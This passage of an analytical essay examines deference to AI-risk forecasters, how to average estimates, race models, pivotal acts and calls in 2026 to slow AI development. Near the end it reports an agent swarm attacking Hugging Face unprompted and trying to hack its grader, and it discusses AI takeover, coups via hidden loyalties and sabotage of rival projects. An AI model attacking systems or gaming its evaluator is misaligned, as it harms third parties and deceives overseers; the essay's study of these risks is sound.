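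This approach doesn't determine the right shares. A donor who divides her money equally between living and future people gives half to each, but if she adds animals as a third group, each gets a third. If the astronomical estimates are right, every dollar she spends on health charities is a serious loss. But she still achieves at least half of the possible good by spending half her money on AI work, provided that the first half does at least as much good there as the second half would. If the estimates are wrong and she has spent everything on AI work, she may achieve nothing.

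Careers are harder to split than money. A graduate can't easily spend half her career on malaria and half on AI, but she and her colleagues can divide the two causes among themselves without having to determine how many people will live in the next billion years.

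## Does the argument ask people to defer to self-appointed experts?

A donor who splits her money between AI work and health charities still needs an estimate of p. Most people will adopt the estimate of someone they trust, and the people who offer estimates have usually spent years worrying about AI.

### Forecasters without a record

People defer to weather forecasters because they can check the forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Nobody can check forecasts of a dominant AI's sudden arrival this way, because it has never happened, and waiting helps very little. Suppose one group gives it a 10% chance over a century, another gives it 0.1%, and both spread the chance evenly over the hundred years. The first group would put the chance of the first 18 years passing without it at 98.2%, and the second at 99.98%.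 The years without it since Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate in 2008 are therefore hardly evidence for one estimate over the other.

The specialists also chose themselves. Suppose 1,000 people read the argument, it convinces 50, and only those 50 go to work on the subject. Nearly all specialists in a survey would then say they believe the argument, even if it were bad and had appealed to them for some other reason. To learn much from their agreement, an outsider would have to know why the other 950 were not convinced. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, suggests that this kind of selection may make even the average view among people who have thought hard about AI risk too pessimistic.

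Part of the argument's appeal may be social. Ben Goertzel, who was building AI systems and knew both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, reviewed Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence* (2015), an article with the same main title. He wrote that Yudkowsky's readers want to feel like members of "an exclusive club of super-brights", though he admitted he was being a bit glib. He had often heard people say that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make AI friendly. Seven years later, Garfinkel had come across the idea that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person able to think clearly about the danger. Some readers will accept an argument because it flatters them, though the argument may still be right.

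Outsiders have trouble checking the reasoning even when they try. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky for weeks, and near the end he wrote that he still didn't understand the argument from chimpanzee and human brains. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he quotes a question Yudkowsky had been asking himself: "What do you think you know, and why do you think you know it?" Hanson took Yudkowsky's answer to be a passage about how far human minds fall short of the best possible ones. It made him feel like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Yudkowsky protested that the passage wasn't an answer to that question. Hanson still wanted a direct argument, because spotting a flaw in a design doesn't teach anyone to build the whole thing.

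Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions that no wider community had tested. Yudkowsky replied that the hardest part of the problem was bound to be further from solid evidence, and that this was no excuse for leaving it out. He was right about that, but his reply doesn't help a reader decide whether p is 10% or 0.1%.

### Borrowed values

Someone who defers to this group may adopt its moral views along with its probabilities. V is astronomical only for people who think that creating vast numbers of happy future beings matters enormously, and Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that few people hold this view. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the group of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarianism, which supports the largest estimates of V, is only one of those theories.

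Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist in two senses. It has decision-making power, but a random sample of the population would be unlikely to resemble its members. It also belongs to a small and privileged part of society, and most of its researchers are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Its ideas already appear in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and a British prime minister has cited Ord.

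Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. Most fields attract people who care unusually strongly about their subject, and nobody asks cancer researchers to be a random sample of the public. But cancer patients already agree that they want a cure, while people don't agree on whether a billion years of modest, sustainable life on Earth would be a success or a terrible waste. Cremer and Kemp point out that such a future could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's original definition, because humanity would have failed to reach technological maturity.

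### Ten endorsers with one source

An outsider might say she isn't relying on any one person, since many able people have reached the same conclusion. How much their agreement helps depends on how they reached it.

Suppose an expert who studies the question independently is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. A person who gives the claim a 0.1% chance should raise that to about 0.3% after one endorsement. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises her estimate to about 98%. But if nine of the ten experts repeat what the first one told them, they would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, so all ten count as one endorsement and she should stay at 0.3%.

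Goertzel thought something like this had happened with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the two best-known writers on the subject. He found that nearly all the core ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at about the same time. He also suspected that the book had helped alarm Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. A newspaper reader in 2015 could have counted five famous names without realising how much of their reasoning might have come from Yudkowsky.

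Goertzel's account needs some qualification. Good had published the central idea decades before Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and in 1998 Bostrom was taking the aftermath of a singularity more seriously than Yudkowsky was. A philosopher who examines an argument closely and still believes it also adds some support for it, even if he learned it from someone else. Goertzel himself credits Bostrom with giving the ideas a rigour they had lacked. Bostrom's support therefore adds something to Yudkowsky's, though it isn't fully independent.

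The same thing happens with timelines, the dates by which people expect AI to reach some level of ability. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people were treating one another's views as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

He then helped to run a survey that asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that 91 users of two online forums answered. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions.

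The large number of people who named themselves may be only weak evidence that they don't defer to others. Clarke and McCaffary admit that they didn't distinguish between deferring to someone and agreeing after examining that person's argument for a while. One reader thought that respondents might be embarrassed to say they had no view of their own, even in an anonymous survey. The sample was small, and anyone could take part. The survey also covered only when advanced AI will arrive, so it doesn't show whom people defer to on whether one AI would outgrow the rest.

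### How to average a disagreement

Suppose an outsider consults both groups and trusts them equally. If one group says that p is 10% and the other says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 5.05%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1%. With a larger panel, the two means can differ much more.

| Estimates of p | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
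| One person says 10%, one says 0.1% | 5.05% | 1% |
| One says 10%, nine say 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.16% |
| One says 10%, nine say 0.001% | 1.00% | 0.0025% |

Nine of the ten people give estimates a hundred times lower in the third row than in the second, but the arithmetic mean hardly changes because it depends almost entirely on the one alarmed person. If that person's estimate rose from 10% to 90%, the mean in either row would rise to about 9%.

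The choice between the two methods can change what a donor should do. In the worked $100 million example, which counts only people alive today, AI work beats ordinary charity if p is above 0.25%. For the panel in the second row, the arithmetic mean is above that threshold, which favours AI work, but the geometric mean is below it, which favours the charities.

Neither method is always right. If one of the two groups is right and the outsider can't tell which, she should use the arithmetic mean, because she has an even chance of facing a 10% risk or a 0.1% risk. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are making rough measurements of the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* includes a comment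 about a forecasting tournament in which a few experts and superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

Copied opinions distort both averages. Suppose the original two people say 10% and 0.1%, and eight others, who have mostly listened to the first, say 8%. Including the eight raises the arithmetic mean from about 5% to 7.4% and the geometric mean from 1% to 5.3%. An outsider who mistook these for ten independent opinions would have been better off with only the original two.

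If V is astronomical, the outsider would do what the alarmed group recommends even if she thought it was almost certainly wrong. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a million that the group is right that p is 10%, and that p is otherwise zero. Her p is then one in ten million. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, $100 million of AI work still saves a million lives on average, compared with 20,000 through ordinary charity.

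Adjusting for how rough the estimates are, or limiting the weight given to tiny probabilities, can block this step. An opposing claim can also block it. Karnofsky, for example, argued that the Singularity Institute was increasing the danger, and someone who follows whoever describes the largest stakes has no way to choose between him and the Institute.

Goertzel noticed another way for large stakes to affect people's estimates. He found that writers often argued formally that the worst case would be extremely bad (V), then talked informally as if they had shown it to be likely (p).

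People's plans can also give a misleading impression of their estimates. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, but concentrates on short timelines partly because they "have more leverage". This can be a sensible way to plan, but other people may infer from the commenter's work that the commenter thinks a short timeline is likely. If they then raise their own estimates, they are treating a choice based partly on leverage as evidence about when automation will happen.

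### Following a person or a number

Readers of Garfinkel's post disagreed about how much it matters whose probability a donor adopts. One took Yudkowsky to believe that AI has about a 99.99% chance of destroying humanity. Preventing pandemics could then save the long-term future in only one case in 10,000, because AI would end it in all the others. If the chance is 50%, preventing pandemics loses only half its value. A funder who switched from the first estimate to the second would value pandemic work 5,000 times as highly.

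Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people shouldn't adopt someone else's estimates one at a time. He inferred that Yudkowsky also expects extra money for AI safety to achieve very little. A donor who takes Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger but keeps her own, more hopeful estimate of d ends up with a combination that Yudkowsky doesn't believe. If she took both of his estimates, she would think the danger was enormous but that almost nothing could reduce it, which is a poor case for giving.

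Ngo preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the corrected worldview some weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research, and Ngo is 10% sure. A donor who defers entirely to Yudkowsky therefore values the research nine times as highly as one who defers entirely to Ngo. But suppose she halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, gives it 30% of the weight, and gives Ngo's figure the rest:

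0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is only about twice Ngo's own figure. But the result depends on the 30%, and a donor who can't judge the arguments will also have trouble choosing that number.

Ngo also thought that deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that original thinkers deserve more of it than cautious people who rarely make a new claim. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but didn't think this made his probabilities more reliable. By 2022, he said, most people in their circle already took the danger seriously, and the open question was whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. Ngo's advice suits a researcher choosing a problem, but a donor comparing causes needs an estimate of how likely the danger is.

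### Public arguments and conventional experts

Yudkowsky has not asked anyone to take his word. Garfinkel, though critical of him, notes that he has put a huge amount of work into explaining his views and has often warned against too much deference. Anyone can read his debate with Hanson, which fills a 741-page book.

Because the argument is published, a patient reader can check some parts of it herself, such as the claim that V cancels when two dangers threaten the same future, or that progress speeds up only if r is above 1. Finding out whether r is 0.7 or 1.2 takes data, and specialists who have data disagree, so on that question she can either defer or leave it open.

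Supporters have sometimes vouched for their method of reasoning instead. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser describes a "Technical Rationality" made up of logic, probability theory, decision theory and the psychology of human error. Goertzel objected that ordinary science has a great track record, while this method has none. Muehlhauser answered that science worked because it came closer to ideal probabilistic reasoning than faith or tradition did. Even if he was right, scientists could also find their mistakes through experiments. People can use probability theory to combine p, d and V, but they have to get the value of p from somewhere else.

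Another reply is that the critics are deferring too. Someone who ignores the event because most economists or government officials ignore it has also accepted a belief because of who holds it. Those officials may never have examined the question, in which case their silence is very weak evidence. The reply is correct, but it only removes a reason for confidence that the event won't happen and doesn't make the alarmed group more reliable.

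It is also hard to say who the proper experts would be. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that political leaders often defer to the AI community, which includes computer scientists, company heads and think-tank researchers. They argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly because they hold different views on whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and what shape technological progress will take over the long run, rather than because they disagree on technical questions. A person can be excellent at training AI systems and have no special knowledge of these subjects. Fisher and Severini want a broader idea of who counts as an expert, which seems right for p in particular, since p depends on supply chains, armies and rival companies as well as software.

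### Whose forecasts did better?

Nobody has a record of predicting the event, but people have made related forecasts that can now be checked. Yudkowsky made several in his youth. In a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes, he extrapolated the trend in computing speed to a singularity in 2021. Garfinkel lists others. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

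Garfinkel says that he picked these examples because they turned out badly, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel still finds the forecast informative because it resembles Yudkowsky's later view of AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky thought a new technology would probably kill everyone soon.

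The 2008 debate is a fairer test, since both men were adults discussing the same question. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario of a small team with a few deep insights. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge. The AI of the 2020s needs vast amounts of computing and data, and large companies build it, so Garfinkel judges that Hanson's side fits the evidence better. These features also bear most directly on p, because a team in a basement could surprise the world much more easily than a company with visible data centres.

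Hanson made mistakes too. He praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in a huge number of statements by hand, which Garfinkel now calls a clear dead end. He expected copies of human brains to arrive first, and in 2019 he allowed a century or more for human-level AI, which now looks far too long. Garfinkel concedes that some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's. Yudkowsky has said that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, advanced much faster than the position he defended in 2008 implied.

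On this record, Hanson deserves more trust about whether one small project will leave everyone else behind, and less about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Yudkowsky saw earlier than almost anyone that AI might be dangerous, but his probabilities and dates should be trusted much less. Ngo said that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He thought it more telling that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years. That would be good evidence if the members had investigated the question independently, but the survey of deference suggests that many of them were following the same few people.

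Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version of his post, he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

### How far has concern spread?

By 2023 the worry had supporters with much stronger scientific credentials than its first ones. That May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning when he proposed new steps towards governing AI worldwide.

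This is a change from 2008. Hinton and Bengio knew the technology in detail and had spent their careers advancing it, so nobody can say they entered AI because they already feared it. Their concern makes it much harder to dismiss the danger as something only a few amateurs worry about.

But the signatories endorsed much less than the five premises. Their one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person could sign it while expecting slow change, many competing AIs and no decisive lead for anyone. It supports giving AI more attention, but not necessarily putting AI first. According to Garfinkel, many people in the field had moved away from the idea of a sudden takeoff by 2022, though others disputed how far. If he is right, concern about AI became less tied to a sudden takeoff as it spread.

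Hinton's alarm is not purely a technical judgement either. Fisher and Severini report him saying that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in disposition and mood, and that he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". He may have been half joking, but he wasn't claiming to have a result that other researchers had missed.

The median estimate that Greaves and MacAskill cite, a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, came from surveying machine-learning researchers, most of whom had not chosen careers in AI safety. This is strong evidence against the claim that only a small circle takes the danger seriously. The typical researcher was much less worried than Yudkowsky but did not dismiss the danger as science fiction.

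The same survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, also gives reason for caution about such figures. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but when asked about automating every human job, they gave a 50% chance within 120 years. The questions are so similar that the 75-year gap is hard to explain unless many respondents had no settled view. One commenter on Clarke and McCaffary's results was pleased that few people deferred to these surveys, since forecasting is not part of an AI researcher's job.

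*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* summarises later surveys, in which the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These surveys took place in or before 2023, before respondents had seen AI take over much of the work of programming. Their dates are probably out of date, and a repeat survey might well produce earlier ones. In METR's 2025 pilot, superforecasters thought a sharp acceleration by 2029 was less than half as likely as the experts did. That gap is much smaller than the gap between 10% and 0.1%, which suggests that people who answer the same precise question disagree less than the public debate implies.

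None of these surveys measured p, the chance that one dominant AI arrives suddenly. They covered catastrophe in general, automation or faster progress, and a person could give high estimates for all three while expecting many AI companies to stay about equally advanced. Reading a 5% risk of catastrophe as a 5% chance of one AI suddenly becoming dominant adds an assumption that the researchers surveyed were never asked to make.

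### Who benefits from being believed?

The heads of AI companies are among the most prominent people to warn about AI, and they have money at stake. A claim that AI will soon be immensely powerful helps a company attract investors, even if it comes with a warning. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, who accuses some chief executives of promoting fear so that governments will protect them from new competitors. Andreessen also has money at stake, since strict rules could reduce the value of his investments.

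Regulation can also hurt the companies that ask for it, by delaying their products or giving outsiders a say in how they train their systems. A chief executive's warning about danger is therefore hard to interpret from outside. The effect of commercial interest on forecasts of speed and power is easier to see, since hardly any AI company gains by telling investors that progress will be slow. Anyone estimating p should be most careful with those forecasts.

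Hinton left Google around the time of the 2023 statement, so he had less to gain from its success. That makes it more credible that his concern is sincere, but it doesn't mean he knows how close the race between companies will be.

Researchers outside the companies depend on money too. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Musk and Tallinn were also important backers of the field. Researchers can apply for bigger grants if they decide the danger is large, but may have to find another funder if they decide it is small. In a later version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp add that the field's dominant approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

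The funding has not prevented criticism. Cremer worked at an Oxford institute that had received grants from Musk and Open Philanthropy, and Kemp at a Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. Karnofsky rejected the Singularity Institute's case for donations in 2012 and later led one of the largest funders of AI safety. His change of position and Garfinkel's criticism of an argument whose conclusion he partly shares are both more informative than another endorsement from someone who believed in the cause from the start. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, and thought this risk might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

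## What follows when people act on the argument?

Someone who thinks Garfinkel's estimate is too high can ignore it, but a group that acts on a much higher one could still affect her, because an AI that dominated the world would dominate her too. Once people start to act, who gets to decide for everyone else matters more than whose forecast she trusts.

### A race that starts because people expect one

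Hanson raised this problem in "Total Tech Wars", a post of 29 November 2008 from his debate with Yudkowsky. Others had been discussing what a group with a short lead might do. Yudkowsky had imagined emulated researchers who make themselves a million times faster than humans within two hours. Carl Shulman thought that a state with a lead could disarm the world's dictatorships, and that no American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private company.

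In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson replied that some people always gain more than others from a new technology, so anyone can describe it as a race, and any race as a total war in which cooperation is foolish. He wrote that "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". A firm that expects its rivals to seize everything has to try to seize it first, even if nobody wanted a fight. Hanson preferred firms that sought profits and came to depend on one another. He asked people not to discuss such a war in ways that could suggest they were preparing for it. He also said that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

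Yudkowsky answered that some technologies are winner-take-all whatever people say about them. He described three cases. In the first, nobody can pull far ahead even if no one shares anything. In the second, one group will dominate unless the leading groups share their discoveries. In the third, a single discovery lets one group take over however much the groups have shared before. A prophecy can be self-fulfilling only in the second case, and he thought AI belonged to the third. Hanson said he was still waiting for a good argument that it did.

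With p at around 1%, Yudkowsky's third case is unlikely. Hanson's warning is still relevant to most possible futures, because a race driven by fear can do harm even if no AI becomes dominant.

### Who chooses the AI's values?

Yudkowsky thought that the makers of a powerful AI should not give it their own values, and he complained in *What I Think, If Not Why* that he had said so over and over. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a first AI would work out what all of humanity would want if people had thought their values through. It would then replace itself with the code that those wishes most coherently supported. He hoped for an AI that gave the world better rules and then faded into the background, but he thought programmers had no right to build in even that.

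Hanson wrote in a comment on the post that an AI following a procedure its makers chose is still doing what its makers want. He added that many people would not be grateful for the procedure and would see an attempt to build such an AI as "an act of war against them".

Yudkowsky replied that a person who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as one who takes all of it, even though both do what they want. He said that by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was just a tyrant who wanted democracy. Yudkowsky was right that the fairer procedure is better, but Hanson was also predicting how other people would react. A foreign government that had not agreed to the procedure and could not inspect the code would have little reason to wait to find out whether the AI's makers kept their word.

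Other readers doubted that the members of such a project could keep working together. One imagined an insider threatening to go public unless the others changed the program to suit him. Another thought that a programmer who cared enough to keep the secret would also care enough to kill to prevent a mistake, and a third said that such a person might be a poor teammate.

### One act to end the danger

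Some people who worried about AI later discussed a more forceful plan called a pivotal act, in which a small group ends the danger in one decisive step, such as using the first safe AGI to destroy the hardware of every other AGI project. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, reports meeting at least a dozen people who were serious about this. They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction, and that another group would eventually build it unsafely unless the first group to build it safely stopped the others by force.

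Critch agreed that the world couldn't safely let every project continue, but he didn't think the first group had to stop the others by itself. He thought a company close to AGI would probably develop other surprising abilities first. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and who could then help regulate AGI. Critch also wanted humanity to have devices that could disable out-of-control AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AI companies to plan to use them.

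He expected a company's plan to sabotage its rivals to do harm long before anyone carried it out. The company would have to hire people who could live with sabotage, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Some would leave and tell the rivals, who would fear for their safety and take more risks to get ahead. If the company did win, it would be under pressure to act before anyone could defend against it.

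One commenter answered that people mostly favour pivotal acts because they have given up on persuading bodies like the United Nations, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another questioned a premise that Critch had accepted, and suggested that a safe AI in the lead might protect people from later AIs by making vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals to reach agreements, without destroying anyone's computers.

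In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could change the world's course through separate acts. He accepted that this would take more coordination, but thought it might be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. This approach depends on outsiders seeing the evidence and acting on it in time, and the other side doubts they will.

### Why a race makes everyone less careful

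*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to make the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of care, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster.

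Unlike a single developer, a team can also lose to a rival. In the model, a team's enmity is how much it minds this, from 0, where it is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, ability varies over the same range as care, and neither team knows how able either of them is. Both start at 90% care. If one team cuts its care by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. A win is worth 0.9 to it and a loss is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. In the half of cases it would have won anyway, the cut adds one point to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team is therefore better off cutting. The other team does the same, and they keep cutting until both reach 50% care, where cutting further would no longer leave either better off.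 Neither is more likely to win than at the start, but the chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 50%.

For teams that don't know anyone's ability, the general result is

chance of disaster = 1 − m ÷ (e × n)

where e is the enmity, n is the number of teams, and m is how much ability varies compared with care. If m is larger than e × n, the chance is zero. The table applies the model's formulas with m set at 1.

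| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Believing the argument for influencing the event can raise enmity. A company that distrusts its rivals' values and thinks the winner will decide the whole future expects to lose nearly everything if a rival finishes first, whereas one that expects to share the market would lose only some money. The first company will take bigger risks to win, even if the winner would in fact get only a larger share of the market. The model therefore supports Hanson's point that expecting total war is dangerous in itself.

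Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead.

The model's numbers are not forecasts. In the model, care only slows a team down, but real companies may lose customers if their products are unsafe. A government could also require every team to take a minimum level of care, so that none could gain by taking less.

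### It takes only one group

Even without a race, a harmful act becomes more likely when many groups can take it on their own. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined groups that all want to do good but have to rely on their own judgement. Suppose any of ten groups could release a dangerous program, the others couldn't undo the release, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 65%, or 88% with twenty groups.

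"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that a group should be slower to act alone if others could have done the same thing and chose not to. This is good advice for anyone considering a pivotal act, but it can also hold back someone who has noticed a danger that everyone else has missed. It works only if the others considered the act and decided against it.

A pause in building AI needs nearly all laboratories to agree, because any one of them can push the technology forward by itself.

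### Why the laboratories were founded

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, with the stated aim of benefiting humanity without having to earn a return for investors.

Two years later the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and who would run it. In a September 2017 email, made public through Musk's later lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his proposed structure could leave him in sole control of AGI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, but didn't think it justified building a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also asked why Altman was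 so keen to be chief executive. Musk left the board in 2018.

The founders agreed that a few people might soon hold enormous power, but this did not help them agree on who those people should be. OpenAI tried to limit the damage in its 2018 charter by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any project with good values and a concern for safety that came close to AGI first. In the race model, this would remove a team at the most dangerous moment. But the promise applies only to a project whose values OpenAI approves of, and companies are least likely to approve of a rival's values when enmity is high.

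Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he had come to believe that the size of the danger depended heavily on the choices of the people who built AI and the societies that governed it. In the terms used here, he thought d was well above zero for someone inside the industry. He expected a careful company to start a "race to the top" by publishing its safety methods and attracting the best staff, which would push its rivals to match it. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

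Amodei admits that this strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers that a bad trade, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

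In the race model, a new company that joins the two teams in the first example raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. It makes the world safer only if its example reduces everyone's enmity from 1 to below two-thirds, or if it makes being careful less of a handicap. Amodei describes something closer to the second. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but this is hard to check because no one can observe how careful OpenAI and Google would have been without Anthropic.

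A similar calculation applies to p, the chance that the event happens. Suppose p is 1% and the event would go badly half the time, so the chance of a bad outcome is 0.5%. A new laboratory raises the chance that the event goes well from 50% to 55%, but the extra competition raises p to 1.2%. The chance of a bad outcome is now 0.54%, slightly higher than before, even though the laboratory achieved what it set out to do.

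### From builders to advisers

The argument also changed what people outside the laboratories did. In April 2025, the career adviser 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI might come by 2030. Only a few thousand people work in the field, so one adviser's choice can noticeably change its size. Many people will reach useful work sooner if 80,000 Hours is right, but if it is wrong, its readers will share the mistake, and some of them would otherwise have worked on pandemics or poverty.

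That same month, Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Leaders have always needed other people's help to seize power, and AI could remove that need. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A company's staff could train hidden loyalties into a system that a government later buys. A few executives could have sole use of an AI that plans and hacks better than anyone else's.

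This work changes the advice that seems to follow from the argument. If the winner of the race could be a threat whatever it believes about itself, helping a well-meaning group win is not enough, because outsiders must also be able to check what the group is doing and stop it. Davidson and his co-authors recommended audits for hidden loyalties, rules against AI that serves one leader's private ends, and giving several parties access to the most powerful systems.

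### How much can anyone blame on the argument?

The emails show that fear of a single winner influenced OpenAI's founding and early quarrels. Amodei's account shows that his belief that insiders could make AI safer led him to start another competitor. It is fair to hold the argument partly responsible for both companies and for some of the speed their rivalry produced.

The argument is not responsible for the whole AI race. Google had bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies would compete over a technology this profitable even if no one mentioned the distant future. States also have their own reasons to compete, as Cade recognised in 1966.

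Not everyone who acts on AI risk accepts the five premises. The argument is to blame mainly where people used it to justify something they would not otherwise have done, such as taking a large risk to build a dominant AI first. It is rarely clear from the public record whether this happened, because the same people usually also stood to gain money and influence.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

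In September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

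He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous one might behave. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning resembles Ord's case for doing specialist work when the danger is close.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
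2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them could increase p, because companies would keep improving their AI in private, as Hanson's UberTool does.

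The two governments with the most influence were less receptive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the slowdown an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China and did not want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. Even a plan to slow down met the difficulty Hanson had warned about, that a group with a plan for the world would have trouble convincing others that the plan was for their benefit.

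On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

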